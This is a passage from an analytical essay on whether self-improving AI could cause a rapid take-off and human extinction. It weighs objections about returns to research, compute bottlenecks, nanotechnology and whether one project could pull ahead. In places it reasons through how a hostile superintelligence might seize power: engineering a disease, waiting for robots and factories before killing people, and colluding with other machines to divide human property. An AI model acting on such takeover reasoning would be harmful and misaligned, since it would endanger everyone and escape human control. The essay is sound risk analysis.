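| 1.0 | 1 month | 4 months | 10 months |
| 1.1 | 0.9 months | 3.6 months | 7.7 months |
| 3.6 | 0.6 months | 2.2 months | 2.5 months |

If *r* is 1.1, the curve reaches infinity after about 16 months, while at 0.9 each doubling takes longer than the last. Yet ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as good, take less than eight months at 1.1 and less than fifteen at 0.9. A government would have trouble responding to either. The objection is not very reassuring unless *r* is well below 1. At 0.5, the software still improves sixteenfold in little more than a year, but the thousandfold gain takes most of a century.

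In the growth equation, the starting pace matters as much as *r*, so people can agree that *r* is above 1 and still disagree about whether the take-off will be hard or soft.

The table also assumes that *r* stays the same, and there is little reason to think it would. The estimates come from years when AI software was young and people did the research. Returns could fall as the easy gains run out, as they do in Thorstad's pond, or jump if someone finds a better approach to the whole problem. If *r* fell from 1.2 to 0.5 after the fifth doubling, about four months of rapid progress would be followed by a long slowdown. After those five doublings, the software would be 32 times as efficient, and the same chips could run 32 times as many AI researchers. Whether that amounts to superintelligence depends on whether the extra researchers are also more capable.

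## The objection that hardware, experiments and the economy set the pace

Even if ideas never got harder to find, researchers who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for chips, test results, money and other people. Yudkowsky's doubling argument leaves out these waits. Critics have questioned this omission since 1998. At first they focused mostly on the economy, but since about 2025 the dispute has been mainly about computing power.

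### More's surge

Max More believed in superintelligence and hoped to become superintelligent himself, but he questioned two of Vinge's assumptions in a short piece for *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a set of replies that Robin Hanson collected in 1998. The assumptions were that superintelligence would follow almost automatically from human-level AI, and that everything would change within weeks once superintelligence existed.

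On the first, More pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. He thought speed alone would not help an AI much, because many slower people can match one fast thinker by dividing the work. This is true of a single machine but less convincing if there are a million copies. He allowed for that case and expected "impressively swift improvements" from it, but no sudden break.

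Max More had stronger doubts about the second assumption. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change anything outside its computer, it would need money and the cooperation of companies, officials and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly rose, because they first had to reorganise their work. He therefore predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which progress becomes faster than ever before but its curve never comes close to vertical.

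In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) gave an economist's version of this argument. He argued that growth depends on the demand for investment capital, which technology determines, and on its supply, which depends on human nature. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience to spend limits the rate of return. In a fast mode, only the world's total wealth would limit investment. He thought past trends pointed to a switch to the fast mode in about 150 years, and that a new technology could bring it forward only by raising returns enormously. In the email exchange with Finney and colleagues, he added that there had always been far more ideas than people could carry out.

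These arguments are about how fast the world changes rather than how fast a program improves. A program that rewrites itself on computers its owner already has can improve without customers. More also assumed that a superintelligence would join the economy and trade with everyone else, as a company does, but one that meant to take over would have less reason to wait for businesses to reorganise. His argument therefore bears mainly on the premise that the machine gains overwhelming power. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point in the same collection, writing that command of physical power would still depend on dealing with the rest of humanity. Vinge disagreed, finding it plausible that the new minds would soon have their own infrastructure. He told More that he still expected a superfast transition but hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

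More returned to the subject with Kurzweil four years later in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). Kurzweil expected the singularity around 2045 and More around the middle of the century, a difference of only about five years. Kurzweil also accepted the word "surge" as a description of what his equations implied. They disagreed about whether the slower parts of technology and society would hold back the faster ones. More thought they would, and cited steel mills, electricity and the telephone, all of which took decades to have widespread effects, and software projects that failed because companies would not change their habits. Kurzweil replied that some farmers still ploughed with oxen and that this had not appreciably slowed down Intel.

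The example works because Intel needs nothing from those farmers. A slow activity holds back a fast one when the fast one depends on it, as a chip designer depends on a factory. Kurzweil assumes in his equations that each gain in knowledge turns into better machines without delay, and More doubted this.

### Exponential curves and S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster, thought Kurzweil's curves would bend. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. The standard formula is

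X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Early on, nearly all the growth still remains, so only the first factor changes and the curve looks exponential. By the time the S-curve has covered 13% of the distance to its ceiling, the matching exponential is about 15% above it. Modis took this as the point at which people can clearly tell the two apart. An exponential fitted the total oil output of the United States about as well as an S-curve from 1859 to 1951, and then it failed.

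Kurzweil agreed that his curves would level off one day, but thought this would happen too late to matter. Modis therefore tried to show that the ceiling was near. From oil, computer chips and world population, he concluded that by the time growth has serious effects on society, at most a 14-fold increase remains. He reasoned that a process less than 10% of the way through its growth cannot yet matter much. Chips are a clear counterexample. The personal computer was already changing office work in 1985, when Intel's new 386 processor had 275,000 transistors, less than 0.01% of the number in Intel's largest processors of 2012.

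Modis expected transistor counts to rise less than eightfold after 2012. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, about 26 times as many as the processor he used as his latest data point, though it is a different kind of chip. His population figures show how unreliable a fitted ceiling can be. The curve he fitted to the twentieth century has population levelling off, but the one he fitted to the past 2,000 years gave a ceiling of 1,750 billion people by the year 2700, which he admitted was closer to fiction than to science.

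Kurzweil's main reply to this kind of criticism was that one technology's S-curve follows another's. In his answer to Lanier, he explained that engineers eventually could not make vacuum tubes any smaller and still keep the vacuum, so transistors took over. He argued that the pressure to find a new approach grows as the limits of the old one become visible. He expected flat chips to reach their limits within ten to fifteen years and three-dimensional chips to come next.

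Modis answered that a chain of small S-curves can itself form a large one. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and then there were none left to find. Computing must have some physical ceiling too, but the early part of a curve reveals very little about where it is. The argument for extinction requires only that this ceiling be above the level at which machines could overpower people, and nobody can determine that level from a chart of transistor counts.

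Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve he wanted. A pessimist could choose Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and a few failed Mars missions, and predict the end of space exploration. Choosing what to measure can mislead just as badly. In the 1998 collection, Alexander Chislenko observed that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. They had first plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and had since moved on to computer speed. He and his son had once calculated how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

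Kurzweil replied that the trend became clearer with every machine he added, and that nobody could find a calculator from 1901 with better price-performance than a computer from 2001. This is a good answer for computing, where speed and price are measurable, but it does not work for his chart of milestones in the history of life and technology, which get closer together towards the present. Much of that data came from Modis, who was frank about its faults. One timeline had reached him without dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some of the data came from a class assignment that a biology professor had put online.

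Modis condensed 302 events into 28 milestones. An exponential curve through them put the next milestone in 2009 and the one after that in 2015, with a new one every six days by 2022. Writing in 2012, he saw no obvious candidate for the 2009 milestone. He also suggested that the crowding of recent milestones might be an illusion, because recent events always seem more important than distant ones. For example, someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the milestone chart, Kurzweil, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called the extension "utterly invalid", but the chart isn't much use as a forecast if it can't be extended.

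### From intelligence to physical power

More had allowed that the physical world might change quickly in one case, if advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived *before* superintelligence. The early writers on seed AI expected the superintelligence to invent nanotechnology for itself. Yudkowsky called this "rapid infrastructure", and it was supposed to free a machine from slow human factories. Bostrom, writing in the same 1998 collection as More, thought that either technology would fairly soon lead to the other. Without nanotechnology, he wrote, a superintelligence would presumably not turn the Earth into a giant computer within days, but important features of the world could still change in a very short time.

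The idea depended on *assemblers*, tiny machines that would build things by placing molecules one at a time and could also copy themselves. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, showed why the copying matters in *Scientific American* in September 2001. A single assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about an ounce of material. But if the assembler consisted of a billion atoms, it could copy itself in one second. After a minute of doubling, there would be more than a billion billion assemblers, and together they could make the ounce in under a thousandth of a second.

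Smalley did not believe such a machine could exist, for two reasons. The "fat fingers" problem was that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and there is no room around them for all the tiny arms needed to control each one. The "sticky fingers" problem was that atoms would bond to the arm carrying them and not come off.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that pick up single atoms. His assemblers would hold reactive molecules and control where they met. He and his colleagues pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell without any fingers. Drexler and Smalley argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, where Smalley also accused Drexler of frightening children. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and that no living thing makes steel or a silicon chip. He saw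 nothing that could guide the reactions without water, since pushing two molecules together does not ensure that they react in the desired way. Drexler said that his designs did not rely on enzymes and would work more like miniature factories, with conveyor belts and positioning devices.

Drexler was right that the first objection applied to a machine he had not described, but Smalley's question about chemistry without water was serious, and the exchange did not resolve it. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that people could do theoretical calculations about such systems but could not reliably predict their eventual speed or accuracy. Twenty years later, nobody had built a general-purpose assembler.

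If Smalley is right, the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario could still order proteins from commercial laboratories, but it could not use those soft proteins, which work in water, to make hard machines that can build almost anything. A hostile superintelligence might still design a disease, since viruses and bacteria already copy themselves, but bacteria cannot repair a power station or manufacture chips.

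The premise about overwhelming power therefore involves two abilities, killing people and doing without them, and an AI might gain the first long before the second. If it killed everyone in the meantime, its electricity would soon fail, so an AI with long-term goals would have a reason to wait until it had robots and factories. Those take years to build, and people would see them. However, companies may build them anyway for commercial reasons, and people would not necessarily see a robot factory as a threat. If Smalley's objection holds, it makes a takeover within days much less likely but does little to rule out a slower one.

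### Computing power and experiments

The newer form of the objection applies to the research that is supposed to produce a superintelligence. Yudkowsky imagined a program that studies its own code and finds a better algorithm, but researchers on large language models usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, which takes a lot of computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments and other work besides the final training of the models it released.

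Training also takes time, often months for the largest models. As with chip manufacture in the doubling argument, a delay that never got shorter would keep growth from becoming infinite. But this delay can shrink, because a more efficient method can train an equally good model in less time. Suppose the first training run takes four months and efficiency doubles between runs. If a company uses half of each doubling (on a logarithmic scale) to shorten the next run and the other half to make a better model, the runs take 4, 2.8, 2 and 1.4 months, and so on, which add up to less than fourteen months. Training time alone would slow a runaway but not prevent it, at least until the runs became too short to shorten further.

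A shortage of chips is harder to get around. Suppose AI systems can do the thinking of a hundred times as many researchers but have no more chips for experiments. To economists, how much this speeds up research depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between chips and researchers, written σ. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more chips per researcher. When σ is high, careful thought can replace many experiments, but when it is zero, every idea needs its own test and extra researchers have to wait for chips.

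A common formula for the rate of research is

Y = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where C is the computing power for experiments and L is the amount of thinking. Both start at 1, and so does Y. The table shows what happens when L rises a hundredfold and C stays the same.

| σ | Research speeds up | Limit with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
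| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 2.5 | 35 times | None |

If σ is below 1, research with a fixed supply of chips has a maximum speed, however much of the kind of intelligence included in the formula is added. That maximum may be high, so the limit does not necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion based on software alone. At σ = 0.8, research could eventually go sixteen times as fast, which would fit more than a decade of progress into a year. At σ = 0.5, its speed could at most double. The formula also leaves out that better software can reduce the computing power that experiments need, which has the same effect as adding chips.

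### Why the estimates conflict

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using figures on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their analysis put σ at about 2.6, which would mean that thinking can easily replace computing power, but the other put it at roughly zero, which would mean that thinking cannot replace computing power at all.

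Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ in how they measure computing power. Suppose a company has enough computing power for ten experiments the size of its best model. A year later it has four times as much, but its best model also takes four times as much to train, so it can still run only ten full-sized experiments. The first version counts total computing power. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies used far more of it per researcher, which looks like easy substitution of computing for researchers. The second version adjusts for the size of the best models. By that measure, experiments did not become cheaper in the same way, and the apparent substitution disappears.

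Which version is better depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that they do. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the improvement they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the older kind of network grows with scale, so AI researchers who could run only small experiments might have badly underrated it.

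Tom Davidson of Forethought drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. The largest models had grown so quickly that companies could not run many more full-sized experiments, yet algorithms had kept improving. He argued that if those experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed. This is evidence against a σ of zero, although companies were also hiring many more researchers and running many more small experiments in those years.

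The answer also affects which estimate of *r*, the returns to research, to prefer. Eth and Davidson's 2025 estimate counts researchers, while Garicano and Imas's more doubtful 2026 estimate counts spending. The more new ideas depend on experiments, the weaker the case for preferring the estimate based on researchers. Cunningham and colleagues' September 2026 finding of weak feedback does not settle the matter, because it covers a period when companies were adding people, AI and chips together.

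The dispute is about a company whose capacity for thought rises a hundredfold while its supply of chips stays the same, and none of these figures come from such a company. Four companies over ten years are also very little data for a forecast so far outside past experience. It would be more informative for a company to cut the computing budget of some randomly chosen research teams, give them extra AI help, and measure how much progress they lost.

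If computing power turns out to be the bottleneck, companies can buy more chips, and AI can help design better chips and the machines that make them. Further improvement would then depend on factories. A new chip plant usually takes two years or more to build and equip, so the take-off would take years, even if designing each new generation of chips took only an afternoon.

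## The objection that no single project would pull far ahead

If a take-off had to wait for new factories, rivals would have time to catch up. Some critics doubt that one project would pull far ahead even if progress were very fast. They expect many programs, companies and countries to improve together, so the first AI with lethal goals would face others almost as capable.

### The singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a *singleton* as a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, internal or external, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

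A machine that rules the world would be one example of a singleton, as would a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. If all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, they would form a singleton without any central governing body. A singleton can contain many independent groups with different goals, and people might hardly notice it in daily life. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because people have formed ever larger units, from bands of hunters to nation states and international bodies.

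The extinction argument depends on one scenario, in which an agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and uses that lead to stop others from catching up. If that agency is a machine with the wrong goals, nobody can override it or correct it later. LessWrong's *Singleton* adds that a singleton might obliterate civilisation as soon as it came to power.

A machine could kill everyone without becoming a singleton, though. One successful attack with an engineered disease would be enough, even if rival machines then destroyed the attacker. The lead a machine needs therefore depends on how much easier attack is than defence. If attack is far easier, it may need no lead at all. If the two are about equally hard, it has to be stronger than all its opponents together, including their computers, money and AIs.

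### Growth across a whole economy

Hanson also doubted in 1998 that improvements would stay easy to find. His paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he had drafted by September 1998 and later writers date to 2001, gives the fullest account of what machine intelligence would do if it spread through the economy like any other technology. In his models, computers get cheaper and take over more jobs, and nobody invents machine intelligence on a particular day.

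Two effects pull against each other. A computer that does one job well makes all the other jobs more valuable, so wages rise at first. But a computer also replaces whoever did that job before, and once machines do most jobs, this second effect can dominate. In his simplest model, the growth rate of world output is

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ),

where a is the growth rate of general technology, h is the growth rate of the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights α, β and γ measure how much output depends on labour, on ordinary capital such as factories, and on computers. When machines can replace workers, the weight on labour moves over to computers, so the h term disappears and γ becomes α + γ.

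Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years. Output grows by 4.3% a year before the change, doubling every 16 years, and by 45% a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months. The numerator becomes five times as large because the weight on labour now multiplies the roughly 35% annual fall in computer prices instead of the 1.5% annual growth of the human population. The denominator roughly halves because extra output can go into making more workers.

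These results are sensitive to the inputs. If all three weights are 20% higher, output doubles in under six months. If people insist on human service in some jobs, so that labour keeps a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, lowering the weight on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is impossible and the growth rate keeps rising.

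In Hanson's alternative, the change could also come quickly. In one example, machines go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three quarters in four years. Wages might then fall below what people need to live on. People who owned a constant share of the world's capital would get much richer, but anyone who lived by working would be in serious trouble.

The model is weak evidence against a runaway project because it assumes competitive markets and a shared level of technology, so no project in it can ever pull ahead. It shows that very fast growth is possible without a single winner, but it doesn't rule one out.

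Hanson's other argument was historical. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. He found that output had grown at a fairly steady exponential rate for long periods and had twice switched to a much faster rate. These are the figures from his preferred curve in the May 2000 revision.

| Way of life | Output doubles every | Becomes the larger part of the economy |
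|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |
| Next, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Perhaps within a century |

The actual economy was doubling about every 15 years in 2000, which Hanson attributed to the switch to industry still being under way. He got the last row by assuming that the next switch would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. If output began doubling every 2.3 weeks in 2041, it would grow by a larger factor in six years than it had since two million BC.

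The exact figure deserves little weight. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list announcement of June 1998, Hanson gave a range of one month to four years for the next doubling time. Another curve in the May 2000 paper fits the data almost as well and gives a range from under three weeks to four years. The abstract of the December 2000 version says only that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days rather than years.

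An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow a thousandfold in 20 weeks, about as fast as a hard take-off. Hanson was therefore willing to accept something close to Yudkowsky's speed, but he doubted that the growth would happen in one place.

### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this for several weeks in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for, and James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to arrive, transform the world and carry great risk. Hanson said they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance at less than 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 10%.

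Yudkowsky and Hanson began from different ideas of what a mind consists of. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could separate a weak AI from a strong one. The human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only people have built cities and rockets. Hanson thought a capable mind was mostly *content*, meaning a huge stock of facts, skills and special-purpose tools. He agreed with Lenat, who had concluded from EURISKO that researchers overrate architecture and that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

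The difference between insight and content matters for the singleton because a small team can discover an insight and keep it secret, while content takes many people a long time to produce. No team could produce as much content as everyone else combined, so even the best one would have to trade with the others.

Large language models have given both sides some evidence. Lenat's team spent decades entering common sense by hand, and a fairly simple training method applied to ordinary text eventually did far better, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the method needs an enormous amount of content written by other people, which any rich company can collect.

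Hanson also expected improvements to spread to rivals, because researchers change jobs, customers take products apart, and competitors copy whatever sells. A team that shared nothing would have to make everything itself. He compared the self-sufficient AI project to older dreams of space colonies and tiny factories that would need nothing from outside. Real companies and cities, by contrast, depend on the rest of the world for almost everything they use.

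Yudkowsky doubted that one AI's improvements would be much use to another. Two people can swap recipes because their brains are alike, but a skill learned by one program may be meaningless to one with a different architecture. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards, because people who adopt a standard can use one another's work. He thought AI researchers in 2008 shared little because their field was young.

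Shulman pointed out that uploading, Hanson's favourite route to machine intelligence, might also let one project pull far ahead. The first project with a working upload could copy its best engineers and have the copies improve the software. The copies would already know everything about the project, and they could work in secret.

Yudkowsky's main historical example was human evolution. Our ancestors' better brains gave them language and tools. Chimpanzees could neither copy these inventions nor trade for them, so they got no share of the gains, and one species ended up in charge of the planet. He gave less weight to farming and industry because human brains had hardly changed during that period. He saw no reason for a curve fitted to it to hold once minds themselves began to improve.

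Hanson noticed that coming first had mattered less with each event in the same series. Early humans replaced nearly all their close relatives. Farmers pushed many hunters off their land, but some of the hunters took up farming. Britain industrialised first and became very rich, but its neighbours were building their own railways within a few decades.

Three or four events are too few to settle which comparison is right for AI, but they suggest a pattern. The leader pulled far ahead when outsiders could not use the innovation, but not when they could buy it or learn it. Belgians could buy a steam engine and work out how to build another. An AI company's competitors are much more like the Belgians than like chimpanzees, at least while people do the research. That might change if the leader's AI were making discoveries that no human engineer could follow.

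Hanson also doubted that an AI would improve as fast as Yudkowsky suggested. He took Yudkowsky to be claiming that an AI might go from unimportant to able to take over the world within about a week, and guessed that this meant growth by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings. That is one doubling every three hours, far faster than anything in his records of economic growth. His guess may be much too high, however. Nobody knows how much more capable than its opponents a machine would have to be, and it could gain a lot of power by taking over computers that other people had built.

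Evidence could count against either position. Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly jump to overwhelming power. Such a jump, or even a much smaller one by a small team with one new idea, would count heavily against him. Yudkowsky thought that once an AI was improving itself, the process would almost certainly either die out or explode, because steady progress would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He would be wrong if AIs did most of the research on their successors for years and several companies still advanced smoothly side by side.

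Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed again over AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without human games. Within three days it was better than the version that had beaten one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his side, since a simple method had surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that a general mind might need very many such tools.

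### How close today's developers are

Epoch AI has tracked which released model scored highest on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, 17 models held the top place up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

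These figures make the race look slightly closer than it was, because they count models rather than companies. o1 took the lead from o1-mini, another OpenAI model that had led for 96 days, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. But Epoch AI treats any difference in score as a change of leader, and some differences were tiny. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0.

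In the autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The index had been rising by about 16 points a year, so two points equaled six or seven weeks of progress. As the title suggests, Anthropic's model was ahead on software engineering, arguably the ability that matters most for self-improvement. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tests of commercially valuable work, while PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed a Google model to lead a different index.

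Other developers are not far behind the leaders either. Epoch AI estimated that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or six months on a stricter definition of catching up. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers could not practise on. Separately, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

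This record covers only released models, and companies also have unreleased ones, such as the internal Anthropic model that *Fable and Mythos 5.2* mentions. Still, it seems to fit Hanson's view much better than the idea of a single project pulling far ahead of everyone else.

Competing projects might not stay close together in a take-off. If two projects follow the same exponential path, one some time behind the other, the delay between them stays the same. But the faster capability doubles, the greater the leader's relative advantage in capability.

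| Delay | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every year | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.1 times | 3 times | 128 times |
| Four months | 1.3 times | 16 times | About 170,000 times |
| Seven months | 1.5 times | 128 times | Over a billion times |

A four-month delay hardly matters if capability doubles once a year, but it could be decisive if capability doubles every week, unless progress hits a limit first. The short gaps of 2024 to 2026 therefore support Hanson's objection strongly for a soft take-off but only weakly for a hard one. In a hard take-off, competitors would have to copy the leader's advances within days to prevent it from gaining a decisive advantage.

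Theft might be that fast. Someone who stole the file containing a finished model would have all of its abilities at once without having to understand them, though they would still need enough chips to run it. This is one way AI can spread more easily than steam engines did. A leading project that saw the danger would work hard on security, and might well have a very capable AI to help.

### Whether many superintelligences would be safer

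If no project pulls ahead, the world might end up with many superintelligences. Bostrom saw the case for preferring this to a singleton. Any state can turn bad, but if a singleton does, the whole civilisation turns bad too. In a divided world, a badly run country may lose ground to its competitors, its people may leave, and others may invade it or show that there is a better way to live. A bad singleton would face no such outside pressure, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

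Bostrom also argued that a singleton of the right kind could be desirable, because some problems may be impossible to solve without one. Rival powers can get into an arms race that none of them wants, with weapons that could kill everyone. Competition can also gradually favour whoever cares least about anything except growth. Hanson's economic model contains a mild version of this, in which the number of machine workers grows so fast that each has less and less to live on. But Bostrom recognised that trying to create a singleton by force in a world with several strong powers could start the war it was supposed to prevent.

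Whether several superintelligences would be safer than one depends on how correlated their faults are and whether good machines can stop bad ones. In a hypothetical example, each superintelligence independently has a 20% chance of having lethal goals. With only one, the risk of disaster is 20%. With five, the risk rises to 67% if a single bad one can kill everybody. If the majority can always restrain the minority, disaster requires at least three bad ones, and the risk falls to 6%.

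Even a reliable balance of power helps only if most of the machines are good. If each of five machines independently has a 70% chance of lethal goals, the chance that at least three have them is 84%, which is higher than the risk from a single machine. If similar training makes all five good or all five bad, having more than one doesn't change the risk.

In 2009 Hanson gave a further reason for optimism, arguing that people should worry less about whether AIs share their values than about whether AIs and people live under the same laws. AIs that trade with one another need secure property and enforceable contracts, so they would have reason not to rob people, since doing so might weaken the rules they all depended on. Similarly, young people don't usually band together to take the savings of older people, who are much weaker.

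Young people have reasons to show the old restraint, since they expect to be old one day and have parents. Superintelligences would have neither reason, and Yudkowsky thought they could agree to protect one another's property while dividing up everyone else's. European settlers in America enforced contracts among themselves but repeatedly broke treaties with the people whose land they wanted. Such an agreement between machines could also become a singleton in Bostrom's sense, which does not require a single ruler. People would have a say in the agreement only if they still had something the machines needed at the time.

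## The early forecasts and mechanisms compared with what happened

People who argued about self-improving AI around 2000 often predicted dates, and some of those dates had passed by November 2026. They also described how somebody would build the first superintelligence, which we can compare with how companies build AI today.

### The dates

| Forecast | What it rested on | Position in November 2026 |
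|---|---|---|
| Good, 1960s: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | His own judgement, with a guess about artificial neural circuits | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Computers matching the brain's hardware | Unclear |
| Vinge, 1993: the singularity not before 2005 or after 2030 | The same | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998: a case for superintelligence by about 2033 | Computers matching the brain by 2024, and software modelled on the brain | Hardware on time, the rest open |
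| Moravec, 1998–99: cheap computers as powerful as the brain in the 2020s, robots as intelligent as people by about 2040 | The size of the brain compared with the retina | Hardware roughly right, robots open |
| Singularity Institute, about 2001: seed AI beyond the human level between 2005 and 2020 | Its own research plan | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 2005: human-level AI by 2029, the singularity in 2045 | The falling price of computing, and progress in brain scanning | Open |

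Good's forecast and the Singularity Institute's have clearly failed. According to later reports, the institute thought the most likely date for its seed AI was 2008 or 2010. It based this forecast on its own project rather than on a hardware trend, so the failure counts mainly against the project.

The thirty years in Vinge's forecast ended in 2023, the year GPT-4 appeared. Nobody had built a superhuman mind by then, but he had predicted only that the means to build one would exist. If, for example, a superintelligence appears in 2029 and uses the methods of 2023 on a larger scale, his forecast could be considered correct.

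Bostrom's 1998 paper made the case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the century, and in a later postscript he put the chance of that below 50%. Readers have often taken the paper as a prediction of superintelligence by 2033, but given those odds, whether it arrives by then will not be strong evidence of whether he was right.

Moravec and Bostrom both started from estimates of how much computing the brain does. Moravec thought a computer could match the retina with a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take a hundred trillion instructions a second. Bostrom considered this figure and another a thousand times higher. He wrote that if Moore's Law held, computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure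 in 2005, and the company's Summit passed the higher one in 2018.

These hardware forecasts were very good, but they were a poor guide to AI. In 2005, nobody knew what program would make Blue Gene/L think. Even if someone had known, the computer might have been far too slow to produce a mind, because the brain's speed is only a guide to how much computing a finished mind needs. The largest training runs of the mid-2020s used more than 10²⁶ operations. A computer running at Bostrom's lower figure would take about 30,000 years to perform that many, and one running at his higher figure would take about 30 years.

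Kurzweil did worse on hardware. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for one human brain, by around 2023. A graphics card at roughly that price then managed about 50 trillion ordinary calculations a second, 1/400 of his forecast, although it was much faster at the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. He could still be right about 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would by then pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell from typed conversation whether they are talking to a person. His forecast of a singularity in 2045 has no comparable test.

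The forecasts still open are mostly the ones with the latest dates, so it means little that they haven't yet been proved wrong. But the record also doesn't show that people who expect machine intelligence are always wrong by thirty years. Someone who set the idea aside in 2010, when the Singularity Institute's date passed, would have been badly surprised by the progress in AI over the next fifteen years.

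### The hand-built seed and the trained network

Yudkowsky expected a small team to write a seed AI by hand, one level at a time, and to start teaching it only near the end.

AI developers worked in almost the reverse order. They trained large networks on enormous amounts of human-written text, and the resulting models could discuss law, medicine and cookery years before they were much help with AI research. The models learned most of their concepts from examples, as Yudkowsky had wanted, but without the separate levels he thought a designer couldn't skip.

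This matters for the extinction argument because hundreds of millions of people had used these systems, and seen them go wrong, before any of the systems contributed much to building its successor. The high cost of training also makes a secret project by a few people much less likely for now.

The change of method also made most of the early safety proposals unusable. The controlled ascent, for example, relied on programmers setting a number for how desirable further growth was. Programmers have nowhere to write such a number in a language model. They can only train it to behave in some ways and not in others, then test whether the training worked. *Creating Friendly AI* assumed that programmers could at least find the system's supergoals.

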